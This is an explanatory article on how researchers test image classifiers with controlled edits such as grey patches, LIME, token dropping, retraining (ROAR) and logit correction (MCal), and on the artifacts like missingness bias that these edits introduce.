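# Controlled image edits for testing vision classifiers, and the artifacts they introduce

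## How an edited image tests a classifier

A controlled edit changes one factor of an image and is meant to leave everything else the same. Researchers use such edits to find out what an image classifier relies on. They cover a dog's head with a grey square, move the dog from a lawn to a beach, or repaint it with elephant skin, and then compare the classifier's new answer with its old one. If the answer changes, the classifier may have been using the factor they changed, or it may have been responding to something else the edit introduced. A grey square also adds four hard edges, and a dog pasted onto a beach is still lit as it was on the lawn. These unintended changes are called artifacts, and much of the difficulty is working out how much of a result they account for.

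### Classifiers and the images they learn from

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. The raw score for a label is its logit, which can be any positive or negative number, or zero. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to zₙ into probabilities. The probability of label i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(z₁) to exp(zₙ). The label with the highest logit is the prediction, and accuracy is the share of images on which the prediction matches the correct label. The list usually has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier returns one of its labels for any input, even television static.

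Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred dog breeds. It has about 1.3 million photographs for training and a validation set of 50,000 more for checking the trained classifier.

Two classifier designs are common in these tests. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and later layers combine the responses over increasingly large areas. ResNet-50, a popular convolutional network with 50 layers, is often tested. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch from the first layer on.

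Training adjusts either kind of network until the right label gets a high score on the training photographs. Nothing in that procedure favours the object over its surroundings. If ducks nearly always sit on water in those photographs, water is good evidence for "duck".

### What ordinary photographs can show

The easiest way to look for such habits is to sort existing photographs by background, pose or lighting and count the classifier's mistakes in each group. But these factors vary together. A cow on a beach is probably also further from the camera than a cow in a field, in stronger light, and standing at a different angle.

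Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, took this route about as far as it goes. Trained annotators saw each of the 50,000 validation photographs next to three prototypical images of its class, and ticked which of sixteen factors set it apart: pose, background, colour, size in the frame, a hand in the way and so on. For most of the analysis the researchers kept one factor per photograph, the ticked one closest to the annotator's written explanation. They then computed an error ratio for each factor:

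error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means the classifier is wrong as often on those images as on the rest. For a vision transformer with 84% overall accuracy, the ratios for texture, partly hidden objects and unusual subtypes of a class ranged from 2.02 to 2.11, so it got roughly a third of those images wrong. The study covered 2,200 models, and models with quite different designs and training had the same weaknesses.

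The ratios are harder to interpret. Annotators ticked pose on 39,862 of the photographs and background on 35,467, so those labels barely distinguish one image from another. They ticked "brighter" on only 95, and only one person labelled each image. The prototypes are the correctly classified images to which ResNet-50 gave the highest probability, so "unlike the prototypes" partly means "unlike the images that are easy for one classifier". Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that errors in ImageNet's own labels are associated with the same factors as the models' errors, so some of the models' apparent errors on texture may come from wrong labels. Better annotation would help with much of this, but the factors would still often occur together. Photographs with an unusual pattern tend to have an unusual colour too, and an object that fills the frame tends to run off its edge.

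Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use the causal hierarchy of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which distinguishes association (which things occur together) from intervention (what happens if someone changes one of them). Data about association do not generally settle questions about intervention. In their example, a network learned to tell cats from dogs on a collection with only dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs. It scored 93.92% on test images with the same pattern, but 45.78%, which is below chance, when the colours were reversed. Test images with the original pattern could not have shown whether the network had learned to recognise cats or dark fur.

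### The controlled edit and its three measures

A controlled edit supplies the missing comparison, the same animal with dark fur and with light. Penzel and Denzler list three ways to get such pairs: capture new images with the factor changed, alter the image by a procedure built for the purpose, or have a generative model make the change. New photographs can differ in more than the chosen factor. For the ObjectNet test set, workers photographed household objects at home, with backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints varied at random. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *ImageNet-E* that these pictures also differ from ImageNet's in other ways, which makes it hard to tell which difference lowers a classifier's accuracy.

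Researchers mostly report the effect of an edit in one of three ways.

The most sensitive measure is the change in the logit of the predicted class, z_c(x) − z_c(x′), where x is the original image, x′ is the edited version, c is the class predicted for x, and z_c is the logit for c. It can reveal an effect even when the predicted class stays the same. When Penzel and Denzler darkened an animal's fur step by step, the predictions of the two networks trained on colour-biased collections changed. A network trained on a balanced collection still predicted "dog", but its logit for "cat" rose. However, logits have no common unit, so two classifiers' logits may be on different scales. An edit that lowers every logit by the same amount also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

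The share of predictions that flip is easier to compare across models. It is the fraction of images whose top label changes, whether from right to wrong, from wrong to right, or from one wrong label to another.

The change in accuracy over a set of images is the most often quoted figure, but it can hide changes in individual predictions. If an edit makes eight correct predictions out of 100 wrong and eight wrong ones correct, accuracy stays the same even though the share of predictions that flip is at least 16%.

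All three measures rest on the assumption that only the tested factor changed. If the edit also changed something else, none of them separates the effects of the two changes.

### Sham edits

A sham edit repeats the editing procedure but leaves the tested factor unchanged. It serves the same purpose as a placebo in a medical trial, which some patients receive because swallowing a pill has effects that do not come from the drug.

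In a hypothetical example, a classifier correctly labels 90% of a set of photographs. A researcher replaces a region of each one with something else, and accuracy falls 14 points, to 76%. To measure how much of that drop comes from the editing itself, the researcher cuts the same regions out of the originals and pastes each one back where it came from. Accuracy on these images is 84%. They still show what the originals showed, so six points of the drop come from the procedure, including the seam, any smoothing along it, and re-saving the file. The other eight come from the replacement. Background studies use a similar control, replacing each background with one from another image of the same class.

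The subtraction is valid only if the two effects add, and they may not, because a classifier can get an image wrong only once. If the six images in a hundred that it gets wrong because of the seam would also fail with the new content alone, then the new content alone causes fourteen errors, not eight. Some images might instead be classified correctly with either the seam or the new content but not with both, in which case the new content alone lowers accuracy by less than eight points.

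*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* (Lund, Vase and colleagues, 2014) tested the corresponding assumption in people. The researchers injected salt solution into the jaw muscles of 46 volunteers, with or without the painkiller lidocaine, and either told them about a painkiller or did not. On a scale of total pain over time, the relief from the drug alone and the relief from the belief alone added up to 6,279, but the two together gave only 5,455. Subtracting the placebo effect from the combined effect, as an ordinary trial does, would have put the drug's effect at about 3,830, when its measured effect was about 4,650. The statistical evidence is thin (p = 0.049), and a result about jaw pain is not evidence about image classifiers, but the design is useful. It had four conditions, while a test with a sham edit usually has three: the original, the procedure alone, and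 the procedure with the replacement. The replacement without the procedure is missing, because nobody can put new content into a finished photograph without some procedure. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) offers one attempt to supply it, which is to change a 3D scene before rendering the image.

Li and colleagues ran a real sham edit, and its results deserve more attention than they gave them. Their tool keeps the object in a photograph and redraws the background with a diffusion model, a generative model that turns noise into an image step by step. An extra term pushes the new background towards busier or plainer textures. The sham sets that term to zero, so that the model adds noise and removes it again without aiming at any change. Across their 4,352 animal photographs, the results for two of the classifiers were these:

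| Classifier | Accuracy on originals | Drop after sham edit | Drop after busier background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.69% | 1.97 points | 13.35 points | 11.38 points |
| CLIP, without further training | 80.01% | 4.88 points | 15.28 points | 10.40 points |

Li and colleagues call the accuracy lost to the editing procedure itself negligible next to the accuracy lost to the changes they tested. That is fair for ResNet-50, but for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the sham edit accounts for almost a third of the drop. CLIP loses more accuracy than ResNet-50 on the raw figures, but less once the sham's effect is subtracted. This correction applies only to edits made in the same way. To resize an object, Li and colleagues first erase it and fill the hole, a step this sham does not include.

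*ImageNet-X* found that background was among the factors most models handled well. A background that differs from those of three prototypes is usually still ordinary, whereas an edit can make the background as busy as the researcher likes.

### Artifacts and unfamiliar images

The artifacts that a sham edit has to catch are of several kinds:

- Cutting and pasting leaves a border, a sharp outline where the original photograph had none.
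- Filling a region with grey, noise or blur adds a pattern of its own, which may resemble something on the list of labels.
- An object from another photograph can arrive with the wrong light or at the wrong scale for its new surroundings.
- An edit can leak the information that it was supposed to remove, as when a blank patch in the outline of a bird still shows where the bird was and what shape it had.
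- The finished picture can have implausible content, such as a teapot with zebra skin.

Leakage is the least obvious of these, and it can be very large. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, studied tests in which researchers delete the pixels that an explanation method rates as most important. They trained a network on the masks alone, the black-and-white maps of which pixels to delete. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this network reached almost 80% accuracy, against 85% for a network given the full images. A more recent paper, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), includes a separate test to reduce this leak. Fills can leak as well. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), blurring entire images still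 left the classifier with an average confidence of 0.32, where random guessing among ImageNet's classes would give 0.001.

No single sham edit covers the whole list. Pasting a region back into its own place reproduces the border but leaves the light, scale and content correct. The eight points in the invented example therefore include any harm done because the new content is badly lit or absurd, as well as the effect the researcher wanted to measure.

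A classifier's score may fall because the edit removed something the classifier depends on, or because the edited picture is an out-of-distribution input, an image so unlike those in its training that training gives no assurance of a sensible result. The score alone cannot distinguish these causes. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, accuracy recovered to 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it in that form.

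As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, retraining does not remove all the ambiguity. The retrained network is different from the one under test and may have learned to use clues that the original did not use. Its accuracy shows how much information survived the edit, but not which part of that information the original classifier used.

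## Blanking out parts of an image

The simplest controlled edit removes part of the image. If a classifier still predicts "pomeranian" after the dog's face is removed, the prediction did not need the face. But researchers can't just delete pixels, because a convolutional network applies its filters to a complete rectangle of numbers, and no number can mark a pixel as missing. They have to fill the gap, usually with a flat colour, and the classifier responds to that colour as it does to any other part of the image.

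### Sliding a grey square across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to find out whether a network locates the object in a photograph or gets by on the surroundings. Their test runs as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the untouched image and record the probability of the correct class.
2. Cover the top left corner with a grey square and run the classifier again.
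3. Move the square by a fixed step, left to right and top to bottom, with a new run at each stop.
4. Plot each probability at the position of the square, which gives a heat map.

In *Visualizing the processing in the input*, Fleuret estimates a region's importance by covering it and subtracting the resulting output from the output for the original image.

Suppose an image consists of four by four blocks, and a dog's head fills the four blocks at the top right. The square covers two by two blocks and moves one block at a time, so it has three positions across and three down. The classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 on the untouched image. With the square in place it gives these (invented) values:

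| Position of the square | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Bottom | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The importance of the top right position is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, and that of the top left is 0.02. The probability also drops at the three neighbouring positions, where the square covers part of the head, so the map shows a smear about twice as wide as the head. A smaller square with a smaller step gives a sharper map but needs more runs. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a 32-pixel square takes 625 runs with a step of eight pixels and 37,249 with a step of one. A small square can also miss parts of the image that the classifier uses, because covering one eye or one of two dogs may hardly change the probability while the other is still visible.

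The best-known example from Zeiler and Fergus is a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball. The network predicts "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but predicts "tennis ball" when the square hides the dog's face and leaves the ball visible. In another photograph, of a car with writing on it, the strongest response in the last convolutional layer is to the writing, but the probability of the correct class depends most on the wheel. So the part of an image that produces the strongest internal response is not always the part that most affects the prediction.

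These maps include a rough control because the grey square also covers parts of the background. If the label stays the same there, a grey square alone is not enough to change it. Zeiler and Fergus used a more deliberate control in a smaller experiment. They covered the same facial part in five photographs of dogs and checked whether the network's internal features changed in the same way each time, then compared this with covering random places. On their measure, where lower scores mean more consistent changes, the eyes and nose scored 0.067 to 0.079 in the fifth layer and the random places 0.107. By the seventh layer the difference had almost disappeared (about 0.069 against 0.073). The experiment used only five dogs, but it included a check on the effect of covering itself, which many later studies lack.

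### LIME

Covering one place at a time works poorly for studying parts of an image that can substitute for each other. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which covers many places at once. It treats the classifier as a black box and approximates its behaviour near one image with a model simple enough for a person to interpret.

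LIME starts by cutting the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which superpixels are visible and which are grey. LIME draws many such lists at random, builds the corresponding images z, and gets the classifier's output f(z) for each. It then looks for weights w that make the linear model g(z′) = w · z′ match those outputs, by minimising

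Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the original image x and the altered image z, and σ sets how fast the weighting falls off with distance, so images closer to the original count for more. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects K superpixels with the lasso, a regression method that sets most weights to zero, and then fits weights for only those K. The superpixels with the largest positive weights are the explanation.

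*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* gives LIME's default settings as 50 superpixels and 1,000 samples. Fifty superpixels can be switched on or off in about 10¹⁵ combinations, so 1,000 samples cover only a tiny fraction of them, and in a typical sample about half the picture is grey. The superpixels' outlines also matter. LIME draws them with Quick-Shift by default, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME (2019)* compares this algorithm with alternatives because LIME can only find relevant areas by switching superpixels on and off.

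Suppose an image has three regions, and the logit for "dog" is 1 when all three are grey. Revealing the head adds 6, the body 2 and the grass 0.5, so the full image has a logit of 9.5, and LIME recovers the weights 6, 2 and 0.5. Now suppose that each grey region also lowers the logit by 1.5, whatever it covers, because the classifier was never trained on flat grey shapes. The weights become 7.5, 3.5 and 2. The ranking is still right, but the grass now has the weight that the body should have. If the drop caused by a grey region depends on its shape, its position or other grey regions nearby, the ranking can also be wrong.

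Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a deliberately bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" from snow. They showed 10 of its predictions, 2 of them wrong, to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Because the same students answered both times, a second look at the pictures may account for part of the change, but the rise from 12 to 25 is large.

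The method's inventors acknowledge its limits. A classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" relies on a property of the whole picture, which no set of superpixels can express. A linear model also cannot represent a classifier that is strongly non-linear even close to the image being explained. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large convolutional network of the time, took about ten minutes.

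### Black, mean colour, noise or blur

Researchers have filled the blanked-out area in several ways. Black is popular because an input near zero has little effect on a simple model. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this reasoning does not hold for a network that adds constants in its layers, or for an image that is only partly black. Black is also often not zero when it reaches the first layer. Zeiler and Fergus, like many others, subtracted the average of the training images from every input, which makes the average zero and black a strongly negative number.

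Hooker and colleagues filled the region with the mean colour, a dull grey or brown, which leaves a flat patch with four straight edges. Noise gives every pixel in the region a random colour. This removes the flatness but adds a fine, harsh texture that few photographs contain. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks (2016)* credits Zhou and colleagues with bringing noise to the sliding-patch test in 2014. Blur replaces the region with a smeared version of itself, so the colours match and the edges are soft.

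Jain and colleagues ran the same experiments with all of these fills. The mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blur did less damage, though it still biased the predictions. A person could also still roughly tell the class of many fully blurred photographs. Blurring a region therefore tests the loss of fine detail and cannot show whether the classifier needs an object at all. A generative model can instead fill the hole with plausible content, but this introduces its own artifacts.

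### What black patches do to a ResNet-50

The experiments by Jain and colleagues are the main evidence that the fill can dominate the result. They define missingness bias as a systematic shift in predictions caused by the way pixels are blanked out, rather than by the loss of their content. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (22 million parameters against 26 million), they left the patches out of the input. Both networks were trained on the same set of photographs, varied only by random cropping and mirroring.

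With half the patches black, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes unrelated to the pictures, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A photograph with black squares on a regular grid looks like a crossword, so that prediction describes the edited image reasonably well but is useless as evidence about the original. ViT-S still spread its predictions across all the classes. For a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50 switched to "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling" depending on which patches were black, while ViT-S predicted "flatworm" or, once, "sea slug".

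Jain and colleagues also varied the order in which they removed patches. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, which suggests that the black squares themselves caused the changes. However, the order came from a saliency map, which rates pixels by their estimated influence on the output, and Hooker and colleagues found that several common maps of this kind rank pixels no better than chance. Some of the "unimportant" patches may therefore have been important. But ViT-S mostly kept its predictions when the same patches were removed in the same order, so they cannot have held much that was essential for recognising the object.

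Jain and colleagues also used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, to score how close the new label was to the old one when a prediction changed. With part of a dog missing, a switch from one terrier breed to another would be understandable. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to its old ones, while ViT-S's were still related.

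The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks (ResNet-18, Inception V3, VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes) and with superpixels in place of squares. It was weaker for very large patches, plausibly because they have less border for the same area. A quarter of a 224-pixel image is 49 patches of 16 pixels or four patches of 56 pixels. If no patches touch, the small ones have 3,136 pixels of border in total and the large ones 896. A single square also has little border, which may be why Zeiler and Fergus, who used one, got maps that look sensible.

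The bias carries over to LIME, which greys out about half the image in a typical sample. Jain and colleagues produced LIME explanations for the same predictions with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. They compared the highest-ranked patches for each of the 28 pairs of colours using Jaccard similarity, the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 would share about two, a similarity of roughly 0.05. The lists for ResNet-50 overlapped little more than random ones, so two users who chose different fill colours would get largely different explanations of the same prediction.

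They then tested the explanations by blacking out the highest-ranked patches and counting how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, they used its own explanation, one from an identical network with a different random start, one from ViT-S, and a random ranking. All four changed the predictions at about the same rate. But this test also uses black patches, and if blacking out any patches can change the prediction, the test can't separate a good ranking from a bad one. The result therefore does not prove that ResNet-50's own explanation was worthless. For ViT-S, the patches were left out instead of blacked out, and the network's own explanation changed predictions most often, while the random ranking changed few.

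### Measuring the bias

Jain and colleagues tracked the bias by the entropy of the predicted classes, which is highest when a classifier predicts all classes equally often and falls when a few of them take over. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class frequencies on blanked and on clean images:

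KL = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of clean images that the classifier assigns to class i, and qᵢ is the same share for blanked images. The result is zero if the two sets of frequencies agree and positive otherwise. It is in nats if the logarithm is natural.

Take a classifier that sorts brain scans into "tumour" and "healthy". On clean scans it predicts each label half of the time. With random patches blanked out, it predicts "healthy" for 80% and "tumour" for 20%. The divergence is

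0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping clean and blanked gives about 0.22 for the same frequencies. In the original order, the divergence equals the fall in entropy when the clean predictions are spread evenly over the classes, as they are here (entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.500 nats). The two measures will be close on ImageNet, where the clean predictions are nearly even.

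The divergence uses only the total number of each answer, so if blanking changed the classifier's answer to "healthy" for half of the tumour scans and to "tumour" for an equal number of healthy scans, the frequencies would stay at 50/50 and the divergence at zero. It also doesn't distinguish biased answers from justified ones. If the black patches cover the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer to what remains, but it still raises the divergence. Sridhar and colleagues partly addressed this by not blanking the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be, and the classifier still leaned towards "healthy".

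### Dropping a transformer's tokens

A vision transformer can process an image with patches left out. It turns each 16 by 16 pixel patch into a token, a list of numbers that includes a code for the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. To remove a region, Jain and colleagues cut the whole image into tokens and then deleted the region's tokens, so the remaining ones kept their position codes. This method needs no fill colour, so the LIME explanations for ViT-S are the same every time. That consistency follows from the method and is not in itself evidence that the explanations are right.

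The comparison with ResNet-50 changes both the type of network and the method of removing patches. In an appendix, Jain and colleagues separate the two effects by painting patches black for ViT-S as well. With black patches, ViT-S was already considerably less biased than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further, so much of the advantage comes from the transformer itself. One likely cause is that the black patches lined up exactly with the tokens, so each token was either all black or untouched. In a convolutional network, filters along every border mix black with the adjacent part of the image.

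They ran a test closer to ordinary use on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where a network has to list all the objects in each image. In 21,634 images with people, they removed the people, apart from areas that overlapped another object, and compared each network's lists of the other objects before and after. The transformer's lists changed less than ResNet-50's. Some change would be correct even with a perfect removal method, because a person is good evidence for a nearby tennis racket.

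Token dropping needs no extra training, but it requires access to the network's internals and does not work for convolutional networks. It is also coarse. Jain and colleagues deleted every token that a region touched, so blanking out a square of 14 by 14 pixels (196 pixels) can remove four tokens, which cover 1,024 pixels. Each patch is either kept or dropped, so methods that fade regions gradually cannot use token dropping. The gaps in the position codes also still reveal the outline of whatever is missing.

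### Retraining on masked images

For convolutional networks, the obvious remedy is to retrain on the blanked images, as Hooker and colleagues did after blanking random pixels. This was part of RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), their procedure for judging methods that rank pixels by importance. For each method, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour in every training and test image, trained networks from scratch on the edited images, and measured accuracy. A better ranking should make accuracy fall more steeply because it removes the useful pixels first.

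One experiment tested the need for retraining on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried information about the label. The features were ranked in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first, and removed in that order. When the model wasn't retrained, accuracy fell early, which wrongly made the ranking look informative. When it was retrained, accuracy correctly held until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones started to go.

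Retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 ranking methods at five levels of removal on three image collections and trained five networks for each combination, or 1,350 in all. Jain and colleagues needed about 20 hours on four graphics processors to train one ResNet-50 on ImageNet. At that rate, Hooker's 450 ImageNet networks alone would take just over a year on the same hardware. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning (2019)* uses eight methods, five levels and three runs each, but reports ROAR only for the small images of CIFAR-10 because ImageNet would have taken too many training runs.

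A good ROAR score may also have little to do with the classifier. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) gives a minimal example in which an image has two pixels and the label is the value of the left one. An accurate ranking puts first whichever pixel the model under test uses. If the model uses the right pixel, ROAR deletes that pixel, and the retrained network can still predict the label perfectly from the left one, so the accurate ranking gets a bad score. A ranking that always puts the left pixel first scores better on average, even though it contains no information about the model.

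The same thing happens with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps before applying ROAR. Blurring a map cannot add information about the classifier, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. The reason seems to be shape, because a blurred map removes compact areas and a sharp one removes scattered dots. They demonstrated the difference on photographs of birds with two kinds of random removal. These are the accuracies of the retrained networks:

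| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels are so alike that the scattered pixels left after blanking preserve most of the picture. Hooker and colleagues also blanked out scattered pixels in the experiments where retraining recovered accuracy. Covering a whole head or background removes much more information.

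Jain and colleagues did less retraining. They trained one ResNet-50 on images with a random half of the patches blacked out, instead of retraining for every ranking method. The retrained network changed its predictions much less readily when patches were blacked out, and its own LIME explanations now did better than random ones in the blackout check. Retraining ViT-S with half of its tokens missing made almost no difference, which supports the view that it could already cope with missing tokens. For ResNet-50, the usual objection still applies that the retrained network is not the one under test. A developer can avoid this by training the network this way before deploying it, but then the choice of test affects the deployed network, which may rely on different features because it learned with half of each image missing.

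### Correcting the logits with MCal

In March 2026 Sridhar and colleagues proposed a much lighter remedy, MCal, which leaves the classifier as it is and corrects its output. If z is the list of logits for a blanked image, the corrected logits are

R(z) = Wz + b

W is a square table of numbers with one row and one column per class, and b is a list with one number per class. Suppose a clean scan has logits of 3 for "tumour" and 1 for "healthy", and blacking out some irrelevant patches changes them to 2 and 3. If W is the identity matrix, which leaves the logits unchanged, and b is 0 for "tumour" and −2 for "healthy", the corrected logits are 2 and 1, and the prediction returns to "tumour". The full matrix W can also correct shifts in one logit that depend on the others.

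MCal learns W and b from pairs of a clean image x and its blanked version x′. It minimises the average of

CrossEntropy[ W f(x′) + b, Class(f(x)) ]

where f(x′) stands for the logits of the blanked image and Class(f(x)) for the label that the unaltered classifier gives the clean one. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the corrected logits give to that label. Written out for a target label c, it is −R_c + ln Σ exp(R_j), where R_j is the corrected logit of class j. The first term is linear in R and the second is a standard convex function, which means that its graph curves upwards everywhere. Because the classifier is frozen, f(x′) is a fixed list of numbers and R is a linear function of W and b. The whole loss is therefore convex in W and b, and any local minimum is also a global one. This would not hold if training also changed the network, since f(x′) would then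 depend on its weights in a complicated way.

Convexity ensures that training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, but Sridhar and colleagues' conclusion that training will always reach the same optimal solution is slightly too strong. Adding the same number to every entry of b changes no probability, so many solutions are equally good. If the training pairs are few enough to fit perfectly, the loss keeps shrinking as the weights grow and never reaches a minimum. In one set of trials, every training run took five seconds or less.

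The image experiments tested MCal on brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope pictures of breast tissue, using the transformer ViT-B16 and black patches. The amount of blanking ranged from none to 15/16 of the patches, with a separate correction fitted for each amount. MCal often reduced the KL divergence more than retraining or changing the architecture did. On the brain scans, however, retraining gave the best result in the comparison, lowering the divergence to 0.00067. On the other two collections, retraining lowered it to 0.027 and 0.022. LIME explanations of the classifier corrected with MCal also improved on the brain scans, as measured by how well the top-ranked patches alone sustain the prediction.

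The comparison with retraining slightly favored MCal, because it had a separate correction for each amount of blanking while the retrained network had to handle all amounts at once. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge this and report that a single correction for all amounts usually does worse than retraining.

A low divergence is also partly built into the method. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to b is zero, so the average corrected probability of each class on the blanked training images equals the share of clean images with that prediction. The divergence is computed from top labels rather than average probabilities, so the match is not exact, but MCal comes close to optimising the quantity on which it is judged. Accuracy is better evidence because it depends on classifying individual images correctly. According to the paper's text, accuracy improved at every amount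 of blanking, but according to the plot's caption it was only "comparable".

A more serious problem is the choice of target. MCal trains the corrected classifier to repeat its prediction for the clean image, whatever the blanking has removed. With 15/16 of a scan black, the tumour will usually be out of sight, but the target is still "tumour". The classifier should become uncertain when the tumour is hidden, yet MCal treats that change as an error to correct. This is a problem for LIME, which measures how far the output falls when evidence is removed. A correction that cancels false drops may also hide some real ones. Sridhar and colleagues report as a benefit that corrected classifiers react less to the removal of their top-ranked patches. That could mean either that the bias has gone or that the correction hides the classifier's dependence on those patches, and the measurement does not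 distinguish the two. Training only on pairs where the blanking leaves the tumour visible would help, but someone would have to mark the tumours first.

### Whether the bias is deep or superficial

Sridhar and colleagues argue that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact", because MCal, a linear correction of the network's output, works so well against it. They present MCal as a challenge to what they describe as the prevailing assumption, that the bias is a deep flaw in how a network represents a blanked image and that only retraining or a new architecture can remove it.

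The disagreement is about whether evidence of the tumour still reaches the logits. If the black patches only add a constant push towards "healthy" at the end of the network, the logits still contain that evidence and a correction can recover it. If the patches disrupt the early layers so badly that the network never detects the tumour, no function of the logits can recover the evidence. MCal's success on brain scans is good evidence for the first account in that setting.

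The setting, however, is favourable. The brain scans have only four classes, so W and b contain 20 numbers, and medical scans resemble each other far more than ImageNet photographs do. ViT-B16 is also a transformer, and Jain and colleagues found the bias to be mild in transformers, even with black patches. They found the severe cases in convolutional networks with 1,000 classes, where predictions shifted to "maze" and "crossword puzzle". A full correction for 1,000 classes has 1,001,000 numbers and could easily overfit, as Sridhar and colleagues warn. It would amount to training a new classifier on the outputs of the old one, so even if it worked, the bias it corrected could hardly be called superficial. Sridhar and colleagues also acknowledge that the bias may be harder to correct in some types of model.

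Some of the recent papers still test older networks. ViT-B16 dates from 2020, and the 2026 version of the ROAR critique by Song and colleagues uses ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Sridhar and colleagues tried MCal on a commercial model, GPT-4o-mini, but with medical exam questions rather than images. An informative next experiment would be to fit MCal's W and b to an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 90% of the pixels replaced, and measure how far the correction raises accuracy from 0.5% toward the 63.53% that Hooker and colleagues reached by retraining.

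## Separating objects from their backgrounds

Retraining on edited images, which ROAR does to judge importance maps, can also show how much an object's surroundings reveal about it. In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016) tried this with AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They used the bounding boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects in 544,539 training photographs and all 50,000 validation photographs. They made a set of objects by cropping each photograph to its box, and a set of backgrounds by painting the inside of every box black. For the backgrounds, they also dropped training photographs in which the object's box took up more than half the picture, which left 289,031.

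They trained one network on each set and one on whole photographs, then tested every network on everything:

| Network trained on | Whole photographs | Objects | Backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.19% | 50.73% | 3.83% |
| Objects | 33.42% | 60.82% | 1.44% |
| Backgrounds | 4.26% | 1.69% | 14.41% |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%, so 14.41% without any object in view shows that the backgrounds contain information about the class, but not that an ordinary network uses it. The network trained on whole photographs classified only 3.83% of the backgrounds correctly. Either it makes little use of backgrounds or the large black rectangles reduce its accuracy, and this experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The object network's 33.42% on whole photographs is also ambiguous. That network was trained on tight crops, and whole photographs both add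 the background and make the objects smaller, so either change could have reduced its accuracy.

When the object is visible, the background improves accuracy only slightly. Adding the background network's outputs to those of the object network raised accuracy from 60.82% to 61.75%.

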